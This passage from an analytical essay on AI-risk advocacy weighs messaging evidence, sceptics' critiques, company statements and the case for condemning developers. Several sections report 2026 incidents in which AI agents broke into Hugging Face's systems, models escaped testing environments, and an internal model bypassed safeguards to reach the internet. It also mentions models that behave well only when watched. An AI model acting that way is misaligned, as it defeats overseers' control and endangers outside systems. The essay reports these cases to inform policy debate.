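The researchers compare the third link to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security, once separate causes, eventually merged into a lasting policy agenda called "the environment". They offer this comparison as a guide to thinking, not a prediction.

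### Thoughts of death

Trippenbach and colleagues also give three psychological reasons to expect extinction messages to fail. The first comes from terror management theory, the idea that people protect themselves from the fear of death by holding more tightly to their self-esteem and their culture's values. By this reasoning, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention but then set off these defences, and people would dismiss it.

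Psychologists usually test the theory by asking some participants to write about their own death and others to write about something else, such as dental pain or watching television. They then measure "worldview defence", for example by asking Americans how much they prefer the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. Researchers call the prompt "mortality salience", a term unrelated to how voters rank issues.

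The largest direct test of this effect, Many Labs 4, did not find it. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff recruited 21 American laboratories and more than 2,200 participants to repeat a well-known 1994 experiment. Half of the laboratories, chosen at random, followed a procedure the team had developed with advice from the theory's own experts, and the others designed their own without it. Neither group reproduced the effect. The final publication covered 1,550 people at 17 laboratories, according to Lakens (2022), partly because the team had dropped data that some laboratories collected before it registered its plan. The average difference was 0.07 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17).

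Three defenders of the theory, including one of its founders, disputed this. They argued that the registered plan required at least 40 people in each condition, and they found a significant effect when they kept only the laboratories that met this minimum. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then reanalysed the data under 45 different rules about whom to include, and most of those analyses counted against the effect. One of the original experts had also objected to the timing, since the laboratories collected their data around the 2016 election. Klein and colleagues accept that their result does not prove that the effect doesn't exist.

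Smaller studies have also failed to replicate mortality salience effects. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* tested 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. *Not so terrifying after all* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports five unsuccessful attempts. One is unusually close to the AI case because 47 participants wrote about the sudden end of all human life. Their answers did not differ from those of people who wrote about dental pain or about losing all their friends and family. That group is too small to be conclusive, but it is the only one in these experiments that thought about extinction.

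The theory still has some support. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of more than 600 studies, concludes that some of the effects are real but that many may be spurious. It advises researchers to expect a correlation of about 0.18, compared with 0.35 in an earlier review. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) confirmed with 3,447 students at 22 laboratories that writing about death brings death to mind. Students who had done so were slightly more likely to complete a fragment such as "COFF_ _" as "coffin". But these thoughts were strongest immediately and weaker after a delay, which fits poorly with the claim that people suppress them at first. Rife and colleagues did not test whether the students went on to defend their worldview.

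An advocate should therefore give terror management theory very little weight when she decides whether to mention extinction. Even if the effect were well established, it would not clearly work against her, because people who cling to their existing beliefs may already believe that technology companies need stricter rules. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence of the effect for AI. Their claim that people avoid conversations about dying, even with those they love, is more plausible, and it may be reason enough not to open with extinction when canvassing door to door.

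### Exponential growth and personal experience

The second barrier is that people underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps multiplying. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1975, including one from 2021 in which even educated people who knew about the bias still showed it. They infer that the public will find recursive self-improvement unrealistic, along with scenarios built on it such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 account of runaway AI progress.

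The bias toward underestimating growth may be real, but it matters only if the listener has to work out the growth for herself. If she hears that "OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028", she has a date and doesn't need to calculate anything. The bias also isn't a reason to talk about jobs instead of superintelligence, because someone who underestimates how fast AI is improving will also underestimate how soon it could do her work.

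Personal experience is a more serious difficulty. The researchers cite the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. The original experiments tested memory, and people who remember a message may not act on it. Still, it is plausible that a parent can imagine losing a child to a chatbot's influence far more easily than a machine taking over the world.

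*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, seems to be a counterexample because it moved the public with a catastrophe that nobody had lived through. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many millions of people remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This explanation fits European viewers better than the film's American audience, most of whom had never seen a bombed city. It also implies that harms can become easier to imagine as events provide examples. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, several months after the researchers wrote, advocates gained a small but real example of AI acting outside its limits, though most voters do not know what Hugging Face is.

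### What a law on chatbots or layoffs would reach

Suppose Congress responded to the suicides by requiring age checks and parental controls on chatbots. OpenAI could comply fully and keep building its automated AI researcher, because no child would talk to that system. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns may stall at measures like these, which "pacify public concern" without giving the state any new capacity to supervise AI.

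Advocates hope that outrage over harms to children will also produce broader rules: safety tests before a model's deployment, independent audits, legal liability, and transparency with protection for whistleblowers. Whether these rules would constrain the building of superintelligence depends on details that a campaign about children has no reason to settle. Tests before public release would miss a model that a company uses only internally, so the duty to test would have to begin at training or at first internal use. Auditors looking for a dangerous research system would need access to unreleased models, not just the conversations they would review to audit a children's chatbot. Liability makes carelessness expensive, but courts could not award damages after a disaster that left no survivors. Protection for whistleblowers carries over most easily, because a law that covered any serious danger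 to the public would protect an engineer who reported a reckless training run as well as one who reported a manipulative chatbot.

Institutions offer another, slower route. Once a regulator has technical staff and a legal right to enter a developer's premises, a legislature can widen its remit with an amendment instead of creating a new regulator. That would be a real gain if the amendment came in time.

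A law on layoffs would do less. Rules requiring notice periods and money for retraining would bind the employers who buy AI but not its developers. A tax on replacing workers with AI could affect developers by reducing their sales, and so the money available for training new models. But the tax would need to be steep, and investors who expect enormous returns from superintelligence might fund the training anyway. OpenAI could also automate its research without laying anyone off.

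In each case somebody has to insist that the bill cover training and internal use. A legislator who has heard only about harms to children will not see why it should, and MIRI expects him to trade that clause away. The clause is therefore much more likely to survive if the people drafting the law know about superintelligence, whatever issue first got voters involved.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, doubts this approach. According to Transformer, he fears that a broad popular movement would drop extinction risk altogether, and that popular demands, such as a halt to new data centres, may be poor policy. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. McCoy has a point about the influence of organised groups, but they will not get a law about superintelligence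 if they don't mention it.

### Naming the goal later, or never

An advocate who starts from a present harm her listeners feel may then tell them what the companies say they are trying to build (a sequential campaign), or she may never tell them (a substitutive campaign).

John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants to start with harms people already feel and move from there to extinction, his main concern. He told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He would approach parents worried about their children and people living near new data centres, and he also says openly that experts think these systems "can kill everybody".

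McCoy's version is harder to classify. He calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centres the "symptoms", and says the disease is unaccountable billionaires concentrating power. He thinks extinction campaigners are fighting the same disease from another angle. But a government could put the billionaires under strict democratic control and then build a superintelligence that nobody could control. Supporters who had learned only about concentrated power would not anticipate that danger.

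The pathway Trippenbach and colleagues propose is closer to substitution than the word "pathway" suggests. In their second step, structural reform, campaigners present each harm as evidence that AI needs systemic governance. None of their steps has campaigners tell the public that companies are trying to build superintelligence, and they think a movement built around catastrophic risk could be counterproductive. Soares's objection about honesty applies mainly here, because people who joined to protect children could later find that the organisers had a different purpose.

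A practical weakness of the sequential version is that nobody has shown that people recruited over a present harm will follow the advocate to the next subject. Waiting for a first legislative victory before raising that subject could also use up most of the time before OpenAI's target of March 2028. A conversation about jobs leads more directly to the company's stated goal than one about a teenager's chatbot, because OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of paid work. Unfortunately, jobs are also the worry that people in the focus groups tended to treat as their own problem to solve.

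## Whether the companies' stated goals should be believed and repeated

When advocates tell voters that OpenAI is trying to build superintelligence, they are repeating what the company says about itself, and some critics object to this. Sceptics think superintelligence is speculation that makes the companies look more capable than they are and distracts from what they already do. Other critics expect AI to become enormously powerful and fear that people who hear this will want to build it first. The two groups disagree about what advocates should say instead, because sceptics want voters to be less impressed by AI, while those who fear a race want voters to understand its dangers better.

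### The sceptics' case

In September 2026 several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied that nobody knows how to create a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that building one would require many key technical innovations, and that making language models larger won't supply them. The companies answer that their models will work out the rest by programming better versions of themselves. Newport calls this a futurist idea from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

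Newport may be right, but he is more confident than the evidence allows. One of his readers pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored about 0.5% in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% on one with features OpenAI designed. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and another of Newport's readers objected that such tests check contained knowledge rather than raw intelligence. The jump in scores makes "many innovations away" look like a guess, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is near.

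AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the social effects of automated systems, cares less about whether superintelligence is possible than about what happens when people assume it is coming. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that the debate then turns to how to align superintelligence with human values, leaving out what kinds of AI citizens want, who should develop them and under what constraints. They argue that this assumption limits policy, when superintelligence should be treated as one of the outcomes that policy can promote or prevent.

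Loi and colleagues also object to the arithmetic behind some warnings. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by practically endless future generations, the result outweighs any harm to people alive today. But the 1% comes from experts' personal judgements about something that has never happened, not from an observed frequency, as with repeated coin tosses. They suspect that this method also leads people to overlook dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracies until countries can no longer cooperate against any large threat.

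In their view, companies have a reason to like talking about extinction risk, because it costs them nothing in the near term. If AI remains controllable, profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, a company can look responsible by funding safety research and avoid questions about its energy use or about chatbots that manipulate users' emotions.

The objection about arithmetic doesn't apply to an advocate who thinks superintelligence could kill the voters she is talking to, because she doesn't need to count future generations. Companies lose nothing by talking about the subject, but a ban on superintelligence would immediately cost OpenAI a great deal. The company says that even its pause in September 2026 came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit. Loi and colleagues also infer, largely from where money and staff go, that attention is being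 diverted. One example is the $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. But we can't learn from grants whether a voter who hears about extinction cares any less about her chatbot's behavior or her electricity bill.

Their complaint about inevitability is better, and an advocate can easily meet it by saying that a company is "trying to build" superintelligence, rather than that superintelligence "is coming". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a related complaint in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling.

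The linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, reject much more of the vocabulary. According to KQED's summary, they see people who promote AI and people who predict doom from it as two sides of the same coin. Introducing an interview with them, the host of the podcast All Tomorrows calls "superintelligence" and "alignment" myths that distract from present harms, and says that stories about rogue AI obscure corporate accountability. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even the term "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist.

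Bender and Hanna criticize talk of existential risk even when it comes from politicians who are trying to restrain the industry. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders published an article warning of AI's existential dangers, and their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, said he had fallen for "Doomer Gloom". The following May, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), an episode of their podcast, discussed a panel he had hosted on the existential threat of AI. Advocates who talk about superintelligence should expect some of the AI companies' fiercest critics to stay out of any coalition they try to build against those companies.

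An advocate can still learn from the point about accountability. "AI could take over the world" names no company, so a listener could hear it as a prediction about something nobody controls. "OpenAI is trying to build AI that outperforms every human" names a company that can answer for the decision, instead of shifting responsibility to the software. Bender would probably still dislike the second sentence, because it implies a future for the technology that she doesn't believe in.

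### Whether the warnings are advertising

Many people suspect that AI executives talk about danger because it makes their products sound powerful, which helps sell them. In *Dear AI Companies*, a June 2026 post, Newport calls this "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the AI companies believe their own warnings, they should stop at once, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to benefit their stockholders.

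Newport's dilemma bears on how the companies ought to behave, but it is a poor test of what they believe. One reader pointed out that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their business posed grave risks, and they carried on. People often continue with profitable work they think is dangerous, particularly when they expect a rival to do it anyway. Another reader noted that the oil companies hid the danger, whereas the AI companies publicise it. That is a fair reason to suspect marketing, though it would be odd to trust the AI companies more if they had kept quiet.

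On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* with a flat no. They distinguish how far to trust a chief executive from how dangerous the technology is, and say that profiting from talk of danger is relevant only to trust. Researchers with no corporate incentives, including Yudkowsky and Soares, were giving the same warnings before these companies existed.

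Executives at the largest technology companies have also been slow to use fear to sell AI. In 2023 Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared the workings of AI to those of a microwave oven. If fear were an obviously good way to sell AI, we would expect Huang, whose company sells most of the chips, to have tried it. A particular company may still be exaggerating, since a young laboratory that needs investors may gain from a reputation for dangerous power, while an established supplier gains from calm. An advocate can avoid vouching for anyone's sincerity by saying "OpenAI says that it is trying to build superintelligence".

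### A goal can be out of reach and still do harm

Newport's September post offers sceptics and advocates common ground. He thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build superintelligence, but that trying to build it is making them dangerous, because people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way.

Newport's example is the attack on Hugging Face. Millions of software developers use AI agents daily with few problems, he writes, but OpenAI gave its agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and released many of them into a poorly contained environment because it wanted quick progress on a hacking test that it considered a milestone towards superintelligence. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate in the hope that one of them wins a navigation contest without crashing. He accepts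 that OpenAI's plans for a stock market listing may have added pressure. But the more he talks to people connected to the companies, the more he believes that commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behaviour. In June he had left open whether the companies meant what they said, but by September he was treating their belief as the problem.

Newport and Soares could therefore both sincerely say that "OpenAI is trying to build superintelligence, and it is taking reckless risks to get there," because the sentence contains no forecast. Newport would expect the attempt to fail and cause more hacking incidents on the way, while Soares would expect success to kill everyone.

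Newport and MIRI would give a lawmaker different advice. Newport wants the companies to make useful products and follow common-sense research safety rules, and he thinks AI can then keep advancing without the dread. MIRI wants work on the most advanced systems to stop. An advocate who needs a sceptic like Newport to support a particular bill should check whether it sets safety rules or stops the work, but she can at least start the meeting with an account of what OpenAI is doing that they both accept.

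### The worry about encouraging a race

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, worries about what listeners will do if they believe the companies. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, an early 2023 essay on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that getting people to care about the risks of AI means persuading them that it could become extremely powerful in their lifetimes and that building it hastily could be dangerous. People won't care about the danger unless they believe in the power, so advocates start with the power. But that part is also easier to understand, so people may accept it before they have heard the rest, and rush to help the people or countries they like build powerful AI first.

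Karnofsky says the friend has adopted a "competition" frame, in which the important question is who builds powerful AI. In a "caution" frame, it is whether a rush to build it could leave everyone worse off. People focused on competition will often want faster development and a more adversarial foreign policy, while those focused on caution will want slower development and more trust between the major powers.

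He says he has seen something like this story happen in several significant cases, but he declines to describe them, so readers can't check his claim. He worries most about national security officials, whom he considers preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries. He rejects the argument that warnings about AI have so far done more harm than good by attracting investment.

OpenAI's history partly supports Karnofsky's fear that warnings can produce competitors. In 2015, months before the company's launch, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Yudkowsky and Soares say on their book's website that they spoke to Altman and Elon Musk before the pair co-founded OpenAI, and told them that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. Altman had heard about the danger and said he believed in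 it, but he still helped to start the company. This counts against Karnofsky's hope that a fuller explanation will keep warnings from producing competitors, because some people who understand the danger conclude that they had better be the ones in charge.

Cold Takes identifies "AI will soon be hugely important" as one of the riskiest messages to spread. "AI could be dangerous" is not much better on its own, because a dangerous technology sounds powerful. People with only a vague idea of the danger may also relax too early. If a company trains its models to stop misbehaving in tests, the public may think the problem is solved, although the models may only have learned to behave well when someone could catch them. Karnofsky would rather people heard how an AI could come to act against the humans who built it. Someone who understands this has a reason not to rush, since building such an AI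 first wouldn't protect her.

He thinks listeners should understand the argument well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed exchange. An advocate with a minute of a senator's time cannot meet that standard, but she can put the part that discourages racing in the same sentence as the goal: "OpenAI is trying to build AI that outperforms every human, and whoever builds it, here or in China, may be unable to control it." If she has to shorten that sentence, she should cut some of the first half.

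Karnofsky was writing when much of the audience had never considered powerful AI. By late 2026, officials could hear the developers themselves frame AI as a competition. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that China is several years behind the United States in producing the most advanced chips in quantity, and that there is "no reason to give a giant boost" to its AI industry (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about restricting chip exports but thinks this adversarial framing will lead to worse outcomes. He reads the essay as affirming Anthropic's commitment to racing towards superintelligence. Altman and Brockman also wrote, in their November statement on limits, that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

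An advocate who keeps quiet about AI's power would therefore do little to hide it from governments, and would mainly leave out the caution. Whom she names as the developer still matters. "China is trying to build superintelligence" merges many companies and government bodies into a single rival and strongly encourages the reply that America must win. Naming the company responsible is more accurate and less provocative.

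### What the companies' conduct shows

Announcing a goal is easy, so a company's actions are better evidence of whether it means what it says. But names and spending are weak evidence. Meta renamed its AI research arm to emphasise superintelligence, according to Outlook Business, and Microsoft used the word in a team's name, but renaming a department is easy too. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, the largest flotation in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). However, a company that only wanted to sell chatbots and coding tools worldwide would also need expensive data centres. Heavy spending shows that a developer expects demand to grow, but not how capable a system it hopes to build.

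Research programmes are more revealing because they are specific. OpenAI set a date for its automated research intern and, by its own measurements, met it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, partly credits recursive self-improvement for the recent gains in Google's Gemini models and their faster releases, according to a Financial Times report relayed in 凤凰网's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026).

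The companies chose these measures, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so 26% is a rough figure. But a rough figure is enough to show what the companies are working on. Anthropic has tried the same way of working outside AI research. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model designed quantum circuits for eight tasks by proposing a design, receiving a score from an automated evaluator and trying again, with no human input between rounds.

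This is strong evidence that OpenAI wants to automate AI research, and good evidence that Anthropic and Google are moving in the same direction. It is weaker evidence that any of them wants superintelligence, because a company might automate research just to save on salaries or ship better products. Advocates still have to rely on the developers' statements for that claim. OpenAI's conduct fits its statements well, since Altman has presented automated research as a way to speed up progress in AI.

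The companies also slowed down several times in 2026, which is the best evidence against the idea that their talk of safety is only talk:

- In the summer OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations after their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems, as PBS reported.
- In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an internal model had bypassed safeguards to gain unauthorised access to the internet.
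- OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, which was relaying the Wall Street Journal.
- On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports his insistence that no security incident had prompted this.

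UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. This suggests that Anthropic doesn't regard safety purely as advertising, because it could have advertised without taking engineers off capabilities work.

But a pause does not show that a company has given up its goal. Anthropic postponed its training run until the model could meet a higher standard, which makes sense only if it still intends to train the model. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some of the lost time, although he promised a longer delay if he was not satisfied by January. OpenAI also paused to improve its safeguards, and Altman and Brockman still call it imperative to build smarter AI.

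Anthropic's new rule on self-improvement shows both a wish to slow down and the limits of that wish. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei described this as a small first step towards a speed limit. He wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to 凤凰网. One would expect this gap from a company that would go slower if its rivals had to, but also from one that enjoys asking for rules it doubts will pass. Anthropic's lobbying on an actual bill with a 60-day wait would help show which kind of company it is.

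If an advocate says in December 2026 that the companies are going "at full speed," opponents can easily correct the claim by pointing to September's pause. "They have slowed down at times, but they are still heading there" is accurate and already accounts for the pause.

### Different things to different audiences

Advocates often accuse developers of reassuring one audience while promising another the opposite. The notes on Yudkowsky and Soares's website contrast Altman's 2015 warning about a threat to the continued existence of humanity with his 2023 testimony to Congress, where he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects as possible concerns. He left out the most alarming concern, the threat to humanity's existence, though he was speaking to the people best placed to act on it. About two weeks later he signed the public statement on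 extinction risk, so the omission can't be explained simply by a change of mind.

The accusation returned in June 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each published a post that mentioned that the world might need to slow AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that full recursive self-improvement could bring enormous good but might also increase the risk of humans losing control. Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence called such posts deliberately vague and said they let the companies promise safety to one group and acceleration to another without committing to anything. One example they gave was a CNN interview in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was asked whether the company wanted the industry to slow down or pause. Clark began by saying that Anthropic had built amazingly powerful technology and would keep building it.

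But Clark also complained that he had a gas pedal and no brake pedal, and said that at some point people might want the option of taking their foot off the gas. When he was asked about losing control of AI, he ended his answer by asking how to keep control over fleets of AI scientists larger and faster than any before, though the campaigners claimed he had avoided the question. Other people worried about AI read the campaigners' account and supplied the missing lines.

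They also made broader objections. Someone who expects great benefits from AI and also fears it can honestly stress the benefits to one audience and the dangers to another. Wanting the option to pause later is also a clear position, and someone who thinks AI will probably go well with sensible precautions could hold it while regarding a pause now as a terrible waste. Anthropic had also made one definite promise, to organise discussions about recursive self-improvement and publish the results, though this fell far short of promising to stop.

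The charge of omission is fair against Altman's testimony and rather unfair against Clark's interview. An omission matters most when the audience has the power to act and the speaker has already voiced the worry in a less important setting. Even then, an advocate should give the dates. By September 2026 Altman was publicly calling an AI takeover of the future one of two very bad outcomes, so "he won't admit the danger" is no longer true. The advocate can read out Altman's 2015 and 2023 statements together and let her audience decide why they differ.

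### Six descriptions of what the companies are doing

Advocates can make mistakes by treating different descriptions of the companies' goals as interchangeable. "Building superintelligence" and "automating AI research" have the best support. "Replacing most human work" needs more care because it mixes a goal with a forecast. OpenAI's charter states the goal only in terms of what the systems can do. LongPort reports Amodei's forecast that AI could replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He was warning about this result, so it would be wrong to say that Anthropic is trying to bring it about.

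The description "building a successor to humanity" fits some individuals. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, summarises a Wall Street Journal essay by David Price about people he calls "cheerful apocalyptics". Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, told Price that it would be OK for humanity to give way if it were really holding the universe back. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants AI to be a "worthy successor". At a birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, says few people hold such beliefs, but those who do occupy very influential positions.

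The article's headline goes well beyond this. Landymore concedes that Sutton doesn't make the decisions at large technology companies. Page's remark at a party over a decade ago doesn't show what Google is trying to build. The closest thing to a company view comes from Anthropic, where some employees reportedly expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems. Lotz notes that others strongly contest this, and that Amodei has rejected the idea and disputed the reporting. Handing over authority is also different from dying out. An advocate who says "Anthropic wants to replace humanity" would be attributing to the company a goal that its chief executive denies.

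"Seeking power over everyone" is a claim about motive, and OpenAI's leaders deny it. Altman and Pachocki wrote that they don't want power concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals. In 2023 OpenAI said that people around the world should democratically decide the limits on the most powerful systems, but admitted it didn't yet know how to arrange this. An advocate may doubt them, but she can make her point without knowing what they privately want. TechRadar quotes Altman warning that a "small handful of companies" could hold power by controlling superintelligence, and OpenAI would plainly be a candidate.

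The phrase "risking everyone's lives" has support from people who have worked at AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Two current Anthropic employees agreed with him, according to Fortune (2026), and Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The companies accept that people could lose control of AI, but Amodei also says that the right choices can make the risks very small. Many experts go from "people could lose control" to "everyone could die", but Newport does not, so an advocate should make that inference in her own name.

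| Description | Support in the record | Companies it fits | Wording that stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building superintelligence | Altman called OpenAI a superintelligence research company; Zuckerberg says superintelligence is in sight; Microsoft has a team for it. Altman and Brockman now want limits on it | OpenAI and Meta; Microsoft in its "humanist" version. Anthropic speaks of "powerful AI", which Mowshowitz equates with superintelligence | "OpenAI and Meta say they are working towards superintelligence." |
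| Automating AI research | OpenAI's target of March 2028; OpenAI's and Anthropic's own measures; Kavukcuoglu's comments on Gemini | OpenAI most clearly; Anthropic and Google DeepMind in their current practice | "OpenAI is trying to build an AI that does AI research, and its rivals already use AI to help build their next models." |
| Replacing most human work | OpenAI's charter, as a goal for what the systems can do; Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs. Altman and Pachocki reject automating everything | OpenAI for the capability; Anthropic only for the forecast | "OpenAI is trying to build systems that outperform people at most paid work. I think that will cost many people their jobs." |
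| Building a successor to humanity | Remarks by Sutton, Faggella and Page; reported views of some Anthropic employees, which Amodei rejects | None, as a company goal | "A few prominent people in AI would accept machines taking humanity's place." |
| Seeking power over everyone | Altman's warning that a few companies could control superintelligence; OpenAI's denials that it wants this | None, as a stated goal; any company that reached superintelligence first, as a possible result | "If OpenAI succeeds, a handful of companies could hold enormous power, and Altman has said so himself." |
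| Risking everyone's lives | OpenAI and Anthropic both say that people could lose control; Coxon's resignation | OpenAI and Anthropic; Meta admits only to "novel safety concerns" | "OpenAI and Anthropic say people could lose control of what they are building. I think that puts all our lives at risk." |

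## Whether to speak of the developers as opponents

An advocate can tell a senator that OpenAI is trying to build AI that people may be unable to control without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Many listeners will conclude on their own that the developers are doing wrong, and advocates disagree about whether to say so themselves. Some think the developers deserve public shame for gambling with everyone's lives, and that politeness has protected them from it. Others fear that shaming them will make the companies less willing to listen to critics and alienate the engineers and executives who could choose to stop the work immediately.

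### The case for condemnation

One reader of Soares's essay on courage was willing to call an industry or a goal evil, but wanted caution about calling individuals evil, because it closes lines of communication and polarises people. Another commenter accepted these consequences more openly than most, replying, "Yes, I am." Safety experts and developers had talked respectfully for a decade, with pleas for gradual change, and well-meaning people had taken jobs at the companies to nudge them in a safer direction. The commenter thought none of this had worked, because the gap between capabilities and safety kept growing, and concluded that advocates should polarise people now, while they still have some moral leverage, because it will be too late once someone has built superintelligence.

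The same commenter blamed Altman, Amodei and two other heads of AI laboratories by name, saying they were "buying people's souls" by paying engineers so much that they ignored their qualms about raising the risk of extinction.

A decade of failed politeness is a good reason to try something else, but it doesn't show that hostility would work better. The companies' pauses in 2026 slightly weaken the premise that politeness failed, though several of those pauses followed break-ins by the companies' own models, so neither polite nor angry critics can claim much credit.

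Shame would affect the companies through the people they depend on. Engineers who can train the most advanced models could find well-paid work elsewhere, and if their friends thought working for these companies was disgraceful, some would turn the job down and others would ask for more money. Investors who manage other people's savings might prefer a less controversial industry. Legislators find it easier to restrict a business that voters despise. Leahy told the Canadian MPs that public acknowledgement of the danger could lead to stigma and then perhaps to a ban.

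Investors have shown few scruples so far, judging by Anthropic's record flotation. Recruitment looks more promising, since Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger, though he may have reached that view without outsiders shaming him. But the engineers who leave for such reasons have the strongest scruples, and the public would want them there when a company considers a reckless training run. Their departure helps only if the company struggles to replace them.

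Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes two opposing camps without calling anyone evil. In his *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because its members think someone will build it anyway and would rather their own company or country did. Camp B thinks nobody should be racing. The 2023 statement on extinction risk did not separate the camps, since Altman and Amodei signed it alongside their critics. The 2025 statement did separate them, by calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it. Tegmark offered it to the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed.

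He finds that Camp A tends to support voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to want binding safety standards like those for medicines. He says most politicians don't know about this division and instead ask him whether he is for or against AI. A lawmaker who has heard Altman warn about extinction could easily assume that Altman and Tegmark want the same law, so the distinction is worth explaining to her.

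Tegmark sorts people by what they want rather than by who employs them. One person at a top company told him they would have signed the 2025 statement if they hadn't feared the professional consequences. He invited others in that position to promise to sign if five or ten colleagues did too, which helps when everyone is waiting for someone else to sign first.

Several readers still disliked the framing. One worried that naming the camps would make them more real, and thought the title encouraged polarisation. Another took a harder line, arguing that advocates had to say that one course would kill everyone and another would not. This reader said that "sometimes you have to shame people", but didn't think people in Camp A were immoral just for holding their position.

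An OpenAI employee's reasons for not signing fit neither camp. The employee wrote that superintelligence has no agreed definition, and that a prohibition would probably push companies or countries to develop it in secret, which would be terrible for safety. This objection is about what a law would do, and someone who holds it could still dislike the race. Altman and Brockman don't fit either camp well, because they want both smarter AI and limits on superintelligence. The two camps help explain a vote or a signature, but they are a poor guide to what a particular person believes.

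### The case for restraint

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the main argument for restraint. It claims that some activists are increasing the risk from AI by spreading the idea that people are one another's enemies. It reasons that promoting enmity makes conflict more likely, and that conflict makes catastrophe more likely. Enmity here differs from conflict in that two parties in a conflict may still be working hard on a deal that suits both, whereas enemies generally aren't looking for one.

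The argument comes from game theory. Suppose Alice becomes convinced that Bob's preferences are the exact opposite of hers. She will then see no point in looking for an agreement, since anything better for him would be worse for her. Real opponents almost never have perfectly opposed preferences, and neither OpenAI's engineers nor their critics want to die. But the more each side suspects the other of bad faith, the less it will search for the agreements that do exist.

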